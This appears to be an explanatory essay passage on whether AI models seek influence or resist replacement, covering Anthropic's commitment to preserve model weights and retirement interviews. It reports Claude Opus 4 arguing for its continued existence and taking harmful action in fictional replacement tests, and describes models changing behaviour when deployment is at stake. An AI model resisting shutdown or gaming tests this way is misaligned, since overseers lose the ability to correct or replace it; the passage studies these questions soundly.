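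Passing a test is also no evidence of a hidden goal. Ofria's digital organisms evaded his test without wanting anything. To identify an influence-seeker, researchers would need to find that the same model changes its behaviour across many unrelated tasks when the change affects its chances of deployment, but not when it affects only task performance or reward. They would have to give the model different information about those chances, and the model would have to believe it. They could also train small models to have each motive and check whether their methods identify the motives correctly.

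### Keeping the weights of every model

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every future model it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons: some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and models might have interests that deserve moral consideration. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if its successor would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means and took harmful action only when it had no other option.

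Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Claude Opus 3, which retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

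Some models' resistance to shutdown helped to bring about a policy of preserving models, but the policy doesn't favour those that resisted. It covers Sonnet 3.6, which hardly objected to being shut down, as fully as Opus 4, which did object. If every model survives and none leaves copies, each has a fitness of 1, calculated as births minus deaths plus one. Fitness then doesn't vary, so its covariance with any trait is zero and preservation doesn't select for any trait.

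Selection can still act before and after a model's weights are stored. Anthropic's promise to keep weights doesn't cover candidates that it never releases or uses significantly, so the decision to release a model still affects whether it survives. Once stored, a model has descendants only if somebody builds on it. Anthropic is also considering whether to keep selected models available to the public after retirement. If it chose the models that objected most, or those whose users protested most, whether a model stayed in use would again depend on its behaviour.

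Whether a promise to keep a model's weights in storage makes it less likely to resist replacement depends on the goal behind the resistance. If the goal is to finish a task or to have influence, the promise would not help, because a stored model isn't running. If the goal is to continue existing, it might. Researchers could test this by telling a model about the promise in half of a set of replacement scenarios and comparing how often it resists. They would also need to include evidence that the promise is credible.
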